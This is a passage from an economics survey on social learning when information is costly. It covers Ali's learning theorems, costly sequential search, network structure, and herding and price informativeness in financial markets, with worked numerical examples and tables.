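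Some problems with a continuous range of actions have this property too. In one of Ali's examples, an agent has one unit of money and invests an amount a in a risky project. She keeps the remaining 1 − a, and the project pays log(2a + 1) if it is good and nothing if it is bad. If her belief that the project is good is μ, her best investment is μ − 1/2 when μ is above 1/2, and zero otherwise. An agent with a belief of 0.3 therefore invests nothing, just as she would if she were certain that the project was bad.

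### When the group learns the truth

Ali's main theorem has three parts:

- In a responsive problem, learning is complete if and only if information is affordable.
- In a problem that is unresponsive at certainty, learning is complete if overturning information is affordable. It is incomplete if all experiments below some positive cost have results within fixed bounds.
- In any unresponsive problem, there are priors and menus for which learning is incomplete even though information is affordable.

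To see the difference the decision makes, suppose the prior is even and the menu has only one experiment, a signal of accuracy 0.6, whose cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across agents.

| Decision | Public beliefs in H at which some agents buy | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the probability of H | All beliefs between 0 and 1 | The group learns the state |
| Choose one of two options | Between 0.4 and 0.6 | The group is right 60 percent of the time |
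| Invest in a project that is good in state H | Between 0.4 and 1 | The group rejects every bad project and two thirds of good ones |

With two options, the signal is worthless once the public belief reaches 0.4 or 0.6, so learning stops there. In the investment problem, a good result at a belief of 0.4 raises an agent's belief only to 0.5, where she still invests nothing. The public belief therefore ends at either 0.4 or 1. Its expected final value must equal its starting value of 0.5, so it reaches 1 with probability one sixth. It reaches 1 only if the project is good, which has probability one half, so the group recognises a good project only one time in three.

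Ali also gives the result for each state separately. Suppose an agent who is nearly certain of L acts as if she were certain. Then, when the state is H, the group always learns it if and only if evidence strong enough to overturn a belief in L is affordable. Such evidence is not affordable in the investment problem, which is why good projects fail.

Complete learning can still take a very long time. For agents guessing a probability, the signal is worth 0.0013 at a public belief of 0.9, so about one agent in 750 buys it. At 0.99 it is worth 0.000016, and only one agent in 61,000 buys it. Agents buy the signal just as rarely when the group is nearly certain of the wrong state.

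The third part of the theorem covers problems where one action is best across a middle range of beliefs. Suppose agents guess a probability, and 0.5 is the only guess allowed between 0.4 and 0.6. The best guess is then 0.5 at every belief from 0.45 to 0.55. If the only signal has accuracy 0.54, nobody with an even prior buys it, however little it costs, so learning never starts.

### Why beliefs keep moving

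Each action multiplies the public odds on L by the probability of that action in state L divided by its probability in state H. If the true state is H, this factor is 1 on average, so the odds are a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value is always its current value. The odds also cannot be negative, so they converge by the theorem used earlier for free signals.

As with free unbounded signals, the public belief cannot settle short of certainty, but here the reason is that some agents keep buying information. If agents are guessing a probability, an affordable experiment has positive value at every belief short of certainty, because any informative result would change their guess. A positive share of agents face a cost below this value, so they buy that experiment or a better one, and their guesses reveal what they learned.

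The only remaining possibility is that the group becomes certain. It cannot become certain of the wrong state, because the odds on L would then become infinite with positive probability, and their expected value could not stay finite.

The same argument works for a choice between two options, but an experiment has value there only if one of its results could change the choice, so the affordable experiments must include some that can overturn the public belief.

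### When everyone faces a minimum cost

If no experiment is affordable, Ali proves that every agent would have to pay at least some amount e > 0 for any experiment, which has the same effect as an entry fee. If g is the largest payoff difference between the highest and lowest actions in either state, nobody buys an experiment unless the public belief is between e/g and 1 − e/g.

For example, suppose the right seed earns a farmer $500 more than the wrong one, and no farmer can run a test for less than $20. Then e/g is 0.04, and farmers stop testing by the time the public belief passes 0.96 or falls below 0.04. They may stop much earlier if the tests are poor.

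To see why the group can then be wrong, suppose that it always learns the truth in state H. The odds on L must then fall to zero in every history. But if the odds start at 1, their expected value stays at 1. Both can be true only if the odds become extremely high in a few histories before falling. This is impossible in the farmers' case, because testing stops once the odds on L pass 24 to 1, and the odds never fall after that. So some histories must end with the odds on L above zero.

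The free-signal benchmark provides a simple check. If signals have accuracy 0.7 and the state is H, the odds on L end at 0.18 with probability 0.845 and at 5.44 with probability 0.155, so their average is 1.

### Complete learning from bounded experiments

With free signals and two actions, learning is complete only if signals are unbounded. Ali gives an example in which agents choose from an infinite list of bounded experiments and learning is still complete. Experiment Xₙ has four results, 1/n, 1/3, 2/3 and (n − 1)/n, and the two extreme results together have a probability of at most 1/n. For any belief, the list contains an experiment that can overturn it, although no single experiment can overturn every belief.

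The printed example is flawed because it sets the cost of Xₙ at 1/n for everyone. Nobody can buy X₁₀ for less than 0.1, so it is not affordable by Ali's definition. When agents are nearly certain, the rare strong result is also worth less than 1/n. The example works if each agent instead has one personal cost that applies to any experiment on the list, and these costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across agents.

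Suppose there are two options, the public belief is 0.99, and the extreme results of each Xₙ have a total probability of 1/n. The middle results are too weak to matter. The best experiment to buy is X₂₀₀, whose strongest result against the crowd has odds of 199 to 1. That result is so rare that the experiment is worth only 0.000025, and one agent in 40,000 buys it. That is enough to keep the belief from settling at 0.99, and the same holds for every belief short of certainty.

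Agents who can tailor their experiments learn far more often. Under the entropy costs discussed earlier, an agent with a unit price of λ and a gain of 1 from being right acquires information whenever the public log odds are between −1/λ and 1/λ. If λ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across agents, about 22 percent acquire information at a public belief of 0.99. Ali's model does not cover this case, because its costs do not depend on the agent's prior belief, but the argument is the same. Only the first agent learned anything when all agents had the same λ, but if λ can be arbitrarily close to zero, some agents acquire information at every public belief and learning is complete.

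### Visible results, repeated tests and different priors

*Social Learning with Endogenous Information* (Ali, 2016) shows that the main result still holds if agents can see their predecessors' experiments and results, provided that almost nobody gets information for free. In the choice between two options with a signal of accuracy 0.6, one visible result moves the public belief to 0.4 or 0.6. After that, nobody buys another signal, so no new evidence arrives and the group is still right only 60 percent of the time. If the signals were both free and visible, the group would learn the truth.

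Repeating a weak test can provide strong evidence. Twelve bad results in a row from a signal of accuracy 0.6 cut the odds by a factor of about 130. If each agent can run the test up to twelve times, some agents may keep buying signals until the public belief reaches about 0.992. If there is no limit on repetition and agents' costs extend down to zero, some agents can afford enough information to overturn the public belief, and learning is complete.

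Differences of opinion can have the same effect. Suppose agents start with different priors and that cheap information is available but none of it is strong. Ali proves that learning is complete if priors range all the way from 0 to 1, and incomplete if they stay a fixed distance from both 0 and 1. When the history alone gives odds of 99 to 1 on H, an agent whose prior odds were 1 to 99 is undecided, so even a weak signal is useful to her, and her action then informs everyone else. The condition for complete learning seems demanding, since it requires some people to start out almost certain of each state.

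### What a planner would do

Ali compares the crowd with a planner who makes every decision, sees every result and discounts future payoffs. A new cost type arrives each period, and the planner sees no payoffs until the end. Whenever the theorem guarantees that the crowd learns the truth, the planner learns it too. If information is unaffordable, neither the crowd nor the planner is certain to learn it.

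The planner continues for longer, because information is useful in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, perfect information is worth up to 1/(1 − δ) times as much to the planner as to a single agent. The planner therefore stops at the latest when the public belief leaves the range from (1 − δ)e/g to 1 − (1 − δ)e/g. In the farmers' example, a discount factor of 0.98 widens this range from 0.04–0.96 to 0.0008–0.9992.

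The planner's results differ most from the agents' when the problem is unresponsive at certainty and the low-cost information available is weak. With two options and a signal of accuracy 0.6, agents stop buying at a public belief of 0.6, because one more result cannot change what they do. If the cost is low enough, the planner keeps buying, because several contrary results in a row could change later decisions, and it eventually learns the truth. The agents settle on the wrong option 40 percent of the time.

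This planner sees every private result, an advantage no real authority is likely to have. Ali leaves open how much a planner without this advantage would achieve when information is costly.

### An apparent conflict over cheap signals

Burguet and Vives found that identical agents who predict a number learn completely if C′(0), the marginal cost of the first bit of precision, is zero. In the model as Vives (2009) presents it in *Information and Learning in Markets*, the cost rises with precision from the start, so a signal of any given precision has the same positive cost for everyone. No such signal is affordable in Ali's sense, so Ali's theorem might seem to imply that learning is incomplete.

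The theorem does not apply here. Ali assumes that every experiment on the menu is informative and that the menu is *compact*, which implies that it includes the limit of any convergent series of its experiments. Normal signals with precisions of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on approach a signal that contains no information, so a menu with all of them either includes an uninformative experiment or is not compact. Ali's proof that everyone faces a minimum cost e depends on both assumptions. Burguet and Vives's model has no such minimum, because the cost falls to zero as the signal becomes weaker.

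The conflict disappears if the menu excludes very weak signals. Suppose a signal of precision r costs 0.01r², so that C′(0) is zero. If agents can choose any precision, public precision grows without limit. If the weakest available signal has a precision of 0.1, it costs 0.0001. Once public precision passes about 31.6, that signal reduces an agent's expected loss by less than its cost, and stronger signals are even less worthwhile. Learning therefore stops, as Ali's reasoning would suggest.

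In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise the condition as requiring that signals, however noisy, be available at a cost arbitrarily close to zero. This requirement is too weak for Burguet and Vives's model, as the earlier example with a fixed price per unit of precision showed.

With two actions and normal signals, C′(0) = 0 was not enough for identical agents to learn the truth, but differences in cost help. Suppose that agents can buy any precision between 1 and 10 at a personal price per unit, and that these prices range down to zero. Some agents can then afford any available signal, and each of these signals can overturn any belief, so the group learns the truth.

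### More than two states

Ali's 2016 paper extends the theorem to more states when actions, states and results all have a natural order, so that higher results are evidence for higher states and the best action is higher in higher states. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) shows that much can change without such an order, even when signals are free.

In one of Chen's examples, an asset is undervalued (state 1), fairly valued (state 2) or overvalued (state 3). Each investor's signal is the state's number plus a normal error with a variance of 1. Buying earns 1 in state 1, where investors expect a rebound, and in state 3, where they ride a bubble, but loses 1 in state 2. Not buying earns 0. Extreme signals are strong evidence for state 1 or state 3, but no signal is strong evidence for state 2 against both of the others. If states 1 and 3 are equally likely and state 2 has a probability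 below about 0.38, every investor buys regardless of her signal. Normal signals would have prevented this herd if there were only two states.

Giving investors a third action can restore learning. Suppose they can also sell a small amount, which is best in state 3. Their actions then separate state 3 from state 1, and Chen proves that they eventually act correctly from every prior. In another example, the outcome depends on the prior even among priors that give all three states positive probability. With the same signals and payoffs, some of these priors lead to correct learning, while others can lead to a wrong herd. This dependence on the prior cannot occur with two states and finitely many actions.

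### Seeing only some predecessors

Ali's proof tracks a single public belief that all agents share, but no such belief exists if agents see different predecessors. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) describes a common alternative, the *improvement principle*. An agent can copy someone she observes and do about as well, and she can do better if she has any useful information of her own.

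*Collective Search in Networks* (Lomys, 2023) studies agents who inspect options at a cost and see only some earlier choices. When everyone sees the full history, learning is complete if and only if costs reach down to zero. Lomys shows that neither direction of this rule has to hold in other networks. Costs that reach down to zero do not ensure complete learning if each agent is linked, directly or indirectly, to only a limited number of others. Even with a minimum cost, the group can sometimes do as well as an agent with the lowest possible cost would do alone.

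Agents who can't see anyone else's choices make this possible. In an earlier example, an agent with an even prior paid 0.1 for a signal of accuracy 0.7, and everyone after her copied her. If some later agents can't see any history, each also starts from an even prior and buys a signal. Anyone who sees the choices of a hundred of these isolated agents can follow the majority and be right more than 99.9 percent of the time without buying a signal. The isolated agents can become steadily rarer, as long as they never run out. So Ali's limits on when an agent buys a signal still apply to that agent's own belief, but they no longer imply that the group stays ignorant.

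*Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) compares networks when signals are free and the number of agents is finite. It uses "responsiveness" to mean how much actions still depend on private signals, which is a property of the network and not of the decision. In a *star* network, only the last agent sees the others, while in a *complete* network, everyone sees all earlier actions.

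With three agents and signals of accuracy 0.9, the last agent is right 97.2 percent of the time in the star and 93.6 percent in the complete network (if undecided agents reject). The last agent does better in the star because the actions of both earlier agents reveal their signals, whereas in the complete network the second agent rejects whenever the first does, whatever her signal is.

The complete network can do better if some signals are much stronger than others. In their second example, one result occurs only in state H, with probability 0.1, so it proves that the state is H. If the first agent rejects and the second adopts, the third knows that the second saw this result. In the star, an adoption could also come from an ordinary good result. The last agent is right 77.05 percent of the time in the complete network and 76.6 percent in the star.

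Noguchi and colleagues also compare networks in which an initial group acts in isolation and everyone after it sees all earlier actions. They find how common conclusive signals must be for each of these networks to be best. If ordinary signals have an accuracy of 0.7, the star is best for any number of agents when fewer than about 12 percent of signals are conclusive, and the complete network is best for an odd number of agents when more than about 32 percent are.

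Charging for signals would favour isolation more strongly. If the signal of accuracy 0.9 costs 0.05, only the first agent in the complete network buys it, and the last agent's accuracy falls to 90 percent. In the star, her accuracy stays at 97.2 percent, because both isolated agents buy the signal and the last agent buys it only if they disagree. In the second example, the same price removes the complete network's advantage. If the first agent rejects, the chance of finding proof of H is worth only 0.02 to the second agent, so she doesn't look for it, and the last agent is right about 75.7 percent of the time in either network.

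## Inspecting options one at a time

A buyer who test-drives a car learns a great deal about that car and nothing about the others. In most of the models so far, a signal was evidence about which action is best, and agents could often choose its precision. When people learn by inspecting options, they choose only how many to inspect, so they acquire information in discrete amounts.

*Social Learning with Costly Search* (Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2016) studies a finite set of options whose qualities are independent draws from the same distribution. Agents act in turn and see every earlier choice, but not what earlier agents inspected or found. Each inspection reveals one option's quality exactly. The first inspection is free, and each further one has a cost that varies across agents and that only the agent herself knows. An agent must inspect an option before she can choose it. Her payoff is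 the quality of her choice minus her inspection costs.

### Whether to look further

Suppose options A and B have qualities uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and agents inspect A first when they have no reason to prefer either. If the first agent finds that A has quality x, B is better with probability 1 − x, and if it is better, the average difference is (1 − x)/2. Inspecting B is therefore worth (1 − x)²/2 to her, and she does it if her cost is below that. This cutoff is 0.245 if x is 0.3, 0.08 if x is 0.6 and 0.005 if x is 0.9.

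The cutoff would be the same if she had nine more options to inspect instead of one. If the next inspection is not worth its cost now, no later one will be either, because the best quality she has found cannot fall.

Now suppose that A has quality 0.6 and that costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2 across agents. The first agent then inspects B with probability 0.4. If she chooses A, the second agent knows that she either inspected only A or inspected both and preferred A. Both possibilities make A at least as promising as B, so the second agent inspects A first and also finds that its quality is 0.6.

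The second agent then has to judge how likely B is to be better. Before anyone acted, the chance was 0.4. If B is worse, the first agent was certain to choose A. If B is better, the first agent chose A only if she did not inspect B, which had probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is better is now 0.24/(0.24 + 0.6), or about 0.286. The average gain if B is better is still 0.2, so the second agent's cutoff is about 0.057 instead of 0.08.

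Each further choice of A lowers the cutoff again, because it gives one more person the chance to have inspected B and rejected it. In this example, after n agents have chosen A, the chance that B is better is 1/(n + 2.5):

| Agents who have chosen A | Chance that B is better | Cutoff for inspecting B | Chance of so long a herd if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.057 | 0.600 |
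| 2 | 0.222 | 0.044 | 0.429 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.016 | 0.130 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

(In a December 2013 draft of the paper, Mueller-Frank and Pai get each cutoff by multiplying the first agent's cutoff by the probability that nobody has yet inspected B. This gives 0.048 for the second agent, which is too low, because it ignores that an agent who had inspected B might have switched to it. The main theorem holds with either formula.)

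### What one switch reveals

A herd on A can last for hundreds of agents and still end when one agent chooses B. Everyone inspects A first, so an agent who chooses B must have inspected both and found B better. Later agents know this, and none of them inspects A again. In the benchmark with free signals, a dissenting action only cancelled one earlier action, and the group could switch back and forth between A and B.

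With more than two options, agents might inspect them in a fixed order, like products along a supermarket aisle. An agent's switch rules out every option before her new choice, and she treats the later options as the first agent would. For example, if her new choice has quality 0.8, she looks further when her cost is below 0.02. The group can only move to better options, and it settles on one after a finite number of agents.

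If A is better, no one ever switches, and agents with low costs keep checking B because they can't see that others already have. In the example, about six of the first thousand agents inspect B, although one inspection would have been enough for all of them.

### When the group finds the best option

Mueller-Frank and Pai prove that the probability that a late agent chooses the best option approaches one if and only if search costs are *not bounded away from zero*, meaning that for any positive amount, some share of agents have costs below it. They exclude cases in which the first agent always finds the best option. Ali's general condition for complete learning, described in the last section, similarly depends on whether some agents can learn at very low cost.

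The argument uses the probability that nobody ever inspects B. Suppose A's quality is below the highest possible, and let pₙ be the probability that the next agent does not inspect B after n agents have chosen A. Costs are independent across agents, so the probability that no agent ever inspects B is the infinite product

p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …

If this product is zero, someone eventually inspects B and the group ends up with the better option. If it is positive, the group may stay with A forever, even if B is better.

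If costs reach down to zero, the product of the pₙ is zero. This needs proof because the pₙ approach one as the cutoff falls, and the product could be positive if they did so quickly enough. Suppose it were positive. Then there would be a lasting chance that nobody has inspected B, so inspecting it would always be worth at least some fixed amount. A fixed share of agents have costs below that amount, so every pₙ would be below some fixed number less than one. But the product of infinitely many such factors is zero, which is a contradiction.

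Conversely, suppose every agent's cost is at least some positive amount. If the product were zero, the value of inspecting B would eventually fall below that amount. From then on nobody would inspect B, so every later factor would be one and the product would be positive, which is again a contradiction.

In the example, where costs are between 0 and 0.2, the product of the first n factors is 3/(3 + 2n), which approaches zero. If costs are instead uniformly distributed between 0.02 and 0.22, agents become less likely to inspect B as the chance that B is better approaches 0.1, because inspecting B is then worth only 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, which is the lowest possible cost. The product approaches one sixth, so if B is better, the group misses it one time in six.

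The expected loss to each agent in such a herd is only 0.02, the lowest search cost, because anyone with that cost would inspect B if the expected loss were larger. But the loss recurs for every later agent, and a single inspection costing 0.02 would end it for all of them. Mueller-Frank and Pai show that welfare approaches the planner's optimum as society becomes more patient if and only if search costs can be arbitrarily close to zero.

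### How fast the group learns

For two options, Mueller-Frank and Pai find that the probability of a late agent choosing the worse one falls to zero at a linear rate, roughly in proportion to 1/n. In the last column of the table, having ten times as many agents makes a wrong herd about a tenth as likely. Learning was also no faster than this with free unbounded signals and two actions.

The theorem holds however rare low costs are, but the group learns more slowly when they are rarer. Suppose one agent in a hundred has a cost between 0 and 0.2, and the rest have costs too high for them ever to look further. The group still finds the better option eventually, but it needs about a hundred times as many agents to become as reliable as a group in which every agent has a cost between 0 and 0.2.

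The distribution of costs near zero also matters. In the example, the share of agents with costs below c is proportional to c. If it were proportional to c², the chance of a wrong herd would fall only at the rate 1/√n, so halving it would take four times as many agents.

The argument also depends on the requirement that agents inspect an option before choosing it. Without this requirement, an agent who sees a long herd on A might inspect B and, if it is poor, choose A without looking at it. The first step of the argument, that everyone inspects her predecessor's choice first, would then fail. Mueller-Frank and Pai defend the requirement with the example of a website, which a customer has to visit before ordering from it.

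### When buyers have different tastes

The theorem assumes that everyone ranks the options in the same way. *Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods* (Hendricks, Sorensen and Wiseman, 2012) drops this assumption. Its model has one new product, of high or low quality. More people like the product if its quality is high, but even then some don't. Each buyer sees the total number of past purchases and has a private hint about whether she would like the product, such as the title of a song. She must search to find out whether she likes it before she can buy it, and the search cost is the same for everyone. Searching is worthwhile if quality is known to be high, but not if it is known to be low.

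Buyers cannot see who searched. Low sales may mean that few people liked the product or that few people tried it.

Suppose that 40 percent of people like a high-quality product and 10 percent like a low-quality one. A buyer who likes the product gains 1 from buying it, and searching costs 0.25. When the public belief that quality is high is 1/12, a typical buyer has a 12.5 percent chance of liking the product. If the most encouraging hint raises that chance to 25 percent, a buyer who receives it is just willing to search, and at lower public beliefs nobody searches.

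A low-quality product always ends up ignored. If people kept searching, about one searcher in ten would buy instead of four in ten, and total sales would eventually reveal the low quality. People would then stop searching, which is the right decision, even though they never become certain that quality is low.

If people keep searching, sales eventually reveal that a high-quality product is good, and everyone who then searches does so for good reason. But if several early searchers happen not to like it, the public belief falls towards 1/12 and people stop searching. Sales then stop too, and they are the only evidence that could correct the mistake. Sales do correct the opposite mistake, because people search when a product is undeservedly popular, and their purchases reveal its quality.

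Hendricks and colleagues also calculate the exact probability of wrongly abandoning a good product. When quality is high, the odds on low quality must on average equal their starting value. In the example, the odds start at 1 and end at either 0 or 11, so they end at 11 with probability 1/11, or about 9 percent. If searching costs 0.3 instead of 0.25, search stops at a public belief of about 0.18, and the probability of wrongly abandoning the product rises to 22.5 percent. This calculation requires hints to vary smoothly enough that the public belief approaches the stopping point without jumping past it.

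Among possible hints, only the strongest affects the long-run probability of wrongful neglect, however rare that hint is. Improving the other hints changes how quickly beliefs move but not where search stops. Hendricks and colleagues argue that reviews by past buyers also leave the long-run probability unchanged. Higher quality makes wrongful neglect less likely, while a higher price makes it more likely. Lower search costs reduce the probability most for products of middling quality, which may help explain why niche products gained from the internet.

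The market can learn for certain that a product is good even though everyone faces the same positive search cost. In Mueller-Frank and Pai's model, such a cost would stop people from searching further, because the crowd's choice, if right for anyone, is right for everyone. Here even a buyer who knows that quality is high must search to find out whether the product suits her, and whether she then buys it adds to the evidence.

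The asymmetry depends on buyers seeing past purchases and having to search a product before buying it. If they saw past searches instead, they could all go on searching a low-quality product because others had. If they could buy without searching, they could all end up buying a low-quality product.

In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) find a similar problem in markets where shoppers, perhaps helped by AI agents, check whether each firm meets their needs. Suppose a suitable firm is worth 6 more than its price to the keenest shopper, and one check costs 1. Once people believe fewer than one in six checks of a firm will succeed, nobody checks it again, even if the true rate is one in five. Lower checking costs make this less likely.

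More informative checks can make long-run learning worse. A caterer may fail a check because the date is taken or because the menu is unsuitable. If the platform reports only that the check failed, later shoppers cannot tell which problem was common. Lucier and colleagues give examples in which, under this kind of reporting, letting shoppers ask more of their questions before buying causes the market to abandon a larger number of useful firms. Better checks improve long-run learning if shoppers see the result of each question and one payment covers all the questions they can ask before buying.

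### A test with unknown songs

Hendricks and colleagues test their model on an online experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Thousands of participants saw a list of 48 unfamiliar songs, which they could play and then download for free. Participants in eight separate "worlds" saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song, with the most downloaded songs listed first. Those in a ninth world saw the songs in random order without download counts. The share of listeners in the ninth world who downloaded a song after playing it provides an independent measure of its quality.

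If the model is right, a good song should end up either widely played or almost ignored, depending on the world. The song with the highest measured quality fits this well. Among the last 200 participants, between 18 and 30 percent played it in five of the eight worlds, but only 2.5 and 3.5 percent did in two others. Across all the songs, the data clearly reject a model in which each song has a single long-run listening rate. The estimated probability that people end up ignoring a song ranges from about 50 percent for the best to 96 percent for the worst. (For the worst songs this is hardly a mistake.)

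Download counts affected which songs participants played but did not make them more likely to download a song after playing it. This suggests that participants used the counts to decide what to try, and did not simply want to own what others owned.

The order of the list complicates this evidence, because people may just play whatever is near the top. In a second experiment, the worlds showed download counts but listed songs in random order. Position still mattered, and the estimates of how often people ignored good songs became too imprecise to be useful. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that beliefs had not yet settled, since the influence of position weakened as downloads accumulated. That is plausible, but the main result may still depend a good deal on the sorted order.

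### When agents see only some predecessors

Mueller-Frank and Pai's theorem also assumes that everyone sees the full history. For other networks, Lomys uses a less demanding standard than always finding the best option. He compares agents with a *searcher*, who sees nobody else's choice and has the lowest search cost any agent can have. *Maximal learning* means that late agents almost always choose the better of two options whenever a searcher would be certain to do so. If that lowest cost is zero, maximal learning is the same as finding the better option, leaving aside cases where search could not help.

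When search costs range from 0.02 to 0.22, a searcher with the lowest cost who acts alone inspects the second option unless the first has a quality of at least 0.8. She misses the better option only if both are above 0.8 and she starts with the worse one, which happens 2 percent of the time. A group whose members see every earlier choice misses it more than 5 percent of the time, because seeing those choices discourages low-cost members from looking further.

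Isolated agents, who see nobody else's choice, can again prevent this. Suppose A has quality 0.6 and B has quality 0.9, and isolated agents are equally likely to start with either option. Those who start with B keep it, and 30 percent of those who start with A inspect B and switch, so each isolated agent chooses B with probability 0.65. As in the last section, someone who sees enough of these choices can rely on the majority, and others can then copy her.

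Lomys gives an example in which the nth agent is isolated with probability 1/n, sees only the isolated agents with probability 1/√n, and otherwise sees everyone except the first agent. Almost all late agents therefore see nearly the full history, yet maximal learning occurs at any search cost. If they all saw the complete history, maximal learning would fail whenever search costs had a positive minimum. The exception for the first agent matters because an agent who sees the first agent's choice knows that every choice she sees came from an isolated agent. Otherwise she could not tell whether a majority reflected many separate judgements or one judgement that many people had copied.

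The theorem's other direction can fail too. Suppose inspection costs can be arbitrarily close to zero, but everyone after the tenth agent sees only the first ten choices. In the original example, suppose also that A has quality 0.6, B is better, and the first agent starts with A. Each agent after the tenth then misses B with probability 0.12. This probability doesn't fall as the line grows, because these agents' inspections help nobody else.

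However, seeing only the person immediately ahead is enough, because it links each agent to all her predecessors in a chain. Improvements pass down the chain, and Lomys proves that the group finds the better option if inspection costs can be arbitrarily close to zero. The disadvantage is that agents may repeat inspections unnecessarily. If the group switched from A to B several agents ago, someone who sees only the latest choice does not know this and may inspect A again.

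Learning may be much slower if each agent sees one predecessor chosen at random. The thousandth agent then has only seven or eight people in her chain on average, instead of 999, so it is much less likely that any of them has compared the two options.

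## Buying information in a financial market

In the models so far, the cost of an action has not depended on how popular it was, just as a restaurant charges the same whether it is full or empty. In a financial market, purchases push the price up, so a trader who follows the crowd pays a price that already reflects what the crowd knows. New information can then be valuable at public beliefs where it would be worthless at a fixed price.

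Suppose an asset is worth 1 in state H and 0 in state L, and a trader can buy or sell one unit. At a fixed price of 0.5, she gains 0.5 if she is right and loses 0.5 if she is wrong. A signal of accuracy 0.7 then has the same value as in the free-signal benchmark, and that value falls to zero once the public belief reaches 0.7.

If the price instead equals the public belief p, a trader with no information of her own expects to gain nothing from either order. Good news gives her a reason to buy and bad news a reason to sell, so a signal decides her order at every public belief. If its accuracy is q, it is worth 2(2q − 1)p(1 − p):

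| Public belief in H | Value of the signal at a fixed price of 0.5 | Value when the price equals the public belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.192 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.168 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.128 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.008 |

Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, show that when signals are free, price adjustments prevent herding in the simplest markets, where traders are unsure only about how a shock affects the asset's value. Herds can form if traders are also unsure whether a shock has occurred.

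### Trading with someone who may know more

The table assumes that everyone can trade at a price equal to the public belief, but whoever sets that price would lose money to traders who know more. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a *market maker*, who posts an *ask* price for selling one unit and a *bid* price for buying one. Traders arrive one at a time. Informed traders know something about the asset's value, while *liquidity traders* have other reasons to trade, such as a need for cash. The market maker cannot tell the two groups apart, and competition keeps its expected profit on every trade at zero.

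In one of their examples, a stock is worth either 1 or 11. If both values are equally likely, one trader in ten knows the value, and the rest buy or sell at random, the ask is 6.5. With probability 0.05, the next trader is an informed buyer and the market maker loses 4.5. With probability 0.45, the next trader is a liquidity trader who buys, and the market maker gains 0.5 on average. The expected loss equals the expected gain, and the same reasoning gives a bid of 5.5.

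The ask is also the stock's average value given that someone has just bought it, so a purchase raises the public estimate from 6 to 6.5. A sale lowers it to 5.5. If the share of informed traders doubles to one in five, the ask is 7 and the bid is 5, so the *spread*, the gap between the two prices, also doubles. On average, the price then reveals nearly everything after about a quarter as many trades.

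Too many informed traders can close the market. Suppose three traders in ten are informed, the high value has a probability of only 0.1, and liquidity traders' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 4. The market maker earns the most from liquidity buyers by asking 3, which yields an expected 0.175 per arrival. At any ask a liquidity trader would pay, it expects to lose at least 0.21 per arrival to informed buyers. No ask breaks even, so nobody can buy. If nobody can sell either, there are no trades to reveal information, and the market stays closed until news arrives from elsewhere.

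### Why prices cannot reveal everything

Glosten and Milgrom's informed traders get their information for free. If they had to pay for it, they would need to earn the money back by trading, which is impossible if prices already reveal it. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, study this problem in a market where everyone trades at once. Anyone can pay a fee to observe one part of a risky asset's return, but nobody can observe the rest.

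Traders who pay the fee demand more of the asset when the news is good, which raises its price. The others can infer only some of the news from the price, because the supply of the asset also varies at random. If some traders pay and others do not, the two groups must be equally well off after the fee.

Now suppose that supply is fixed. If any traders pay, the price reveals the news exactly, so each of them would do better to keep the fee and learn the news from the price. If nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and someone would gain from paying, provided the fee is not too high. Neither situation is then an equilibrium. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that prices cannot fully reflect costly information, because those who gathered it would earn nothing from it.

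With random supply, they can calculate how much the price reveals. When some traders pay and others do not, the squared correlation between the price and the news is

1 − (exp(2ac) − 1)/n,

where a measures aversion to risk, c is the fee, and n is the variance of the visible part of the return divided by the variance of the other part. With a = 1, c = 0.05 and n = 1, this is about 0.89. The amount of noise in supply does not appear in the formula. More noise hides the news better and makes it more profitable to know, so more traders pay, until the price is exactly as informative as before.

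### A signal at a fixed cost

In a sequence of trades, the same conflict develops over time, because traders profit less from information as the price approaches the asset's true value. *Informational and Allocative Efficiency in Financial Markets with Costly Information* (Nikandrova, 2014) adds costly signals to Glosten and Milgrom's market. The asset is worth 1 or 0. A share μ of the traders are *value traders*, who can each buy a signal of accuracy q at a cost c before trading. The rest are liquidity traders. Each has a private valuation between 0 and 1, and buys if it is above the ask or sells if it is below the bid.

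A value trader who has bought a signal buys the asset after good news and sells after bad news. Her profit is the signal's value with no spread, 2(2q − 1)p(1 − p), minus her expected loss to the spread and minus c. A value trader without a signal does not trade whenever there is a spread.

The spread depends on how many value traders the market maker thinks have bought signals. Nikandrova's welfare simulation uses q = 0.7, μ = 0.4 and c = 0.1. With these values and a public belief of 0.8, if no value trader bought the signal, there would be no spread, the signal would be worth 0.128, and each of them would want it. If they all bought it, the market maker would ask 0.88 and bid 0.76, the signal would be worth only 0.062, and none of them would want it. In equilibrium, each buys it with a probability of about 0.23, and the resulting spread reduces the signal's value to its cost of 0.1.

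| Public belief | Value of the signal with no spread | Share of value traders who buy it | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 100% | 0.410 | 0.590 |
| 0.60 | 0.192 | 100% | 0.523 | 0.696 |
| 0.70 | 0.168 | 74% | 0.652 | 0.782 |
| 0.80 | 0.128 | 23% | 0.788 | 0.838 |
| 0.85 | 0.102 | 1% | 0.849 | 0.853 |

All value traders buy the signal while the public belief is between about 0.37 and 0.63. Outside that range, the share who buy falls gradually, even though every trader has the same cost and can only buy one fixed signal or none. Each purchase widens the spread and makes the others less profitable, so fewer purchases remain profitable as the signal loses value.

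Buying ends where the signal would be worth only its cost even with no spread, at public beliefs of

p = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − c/(2(2q − 1))).

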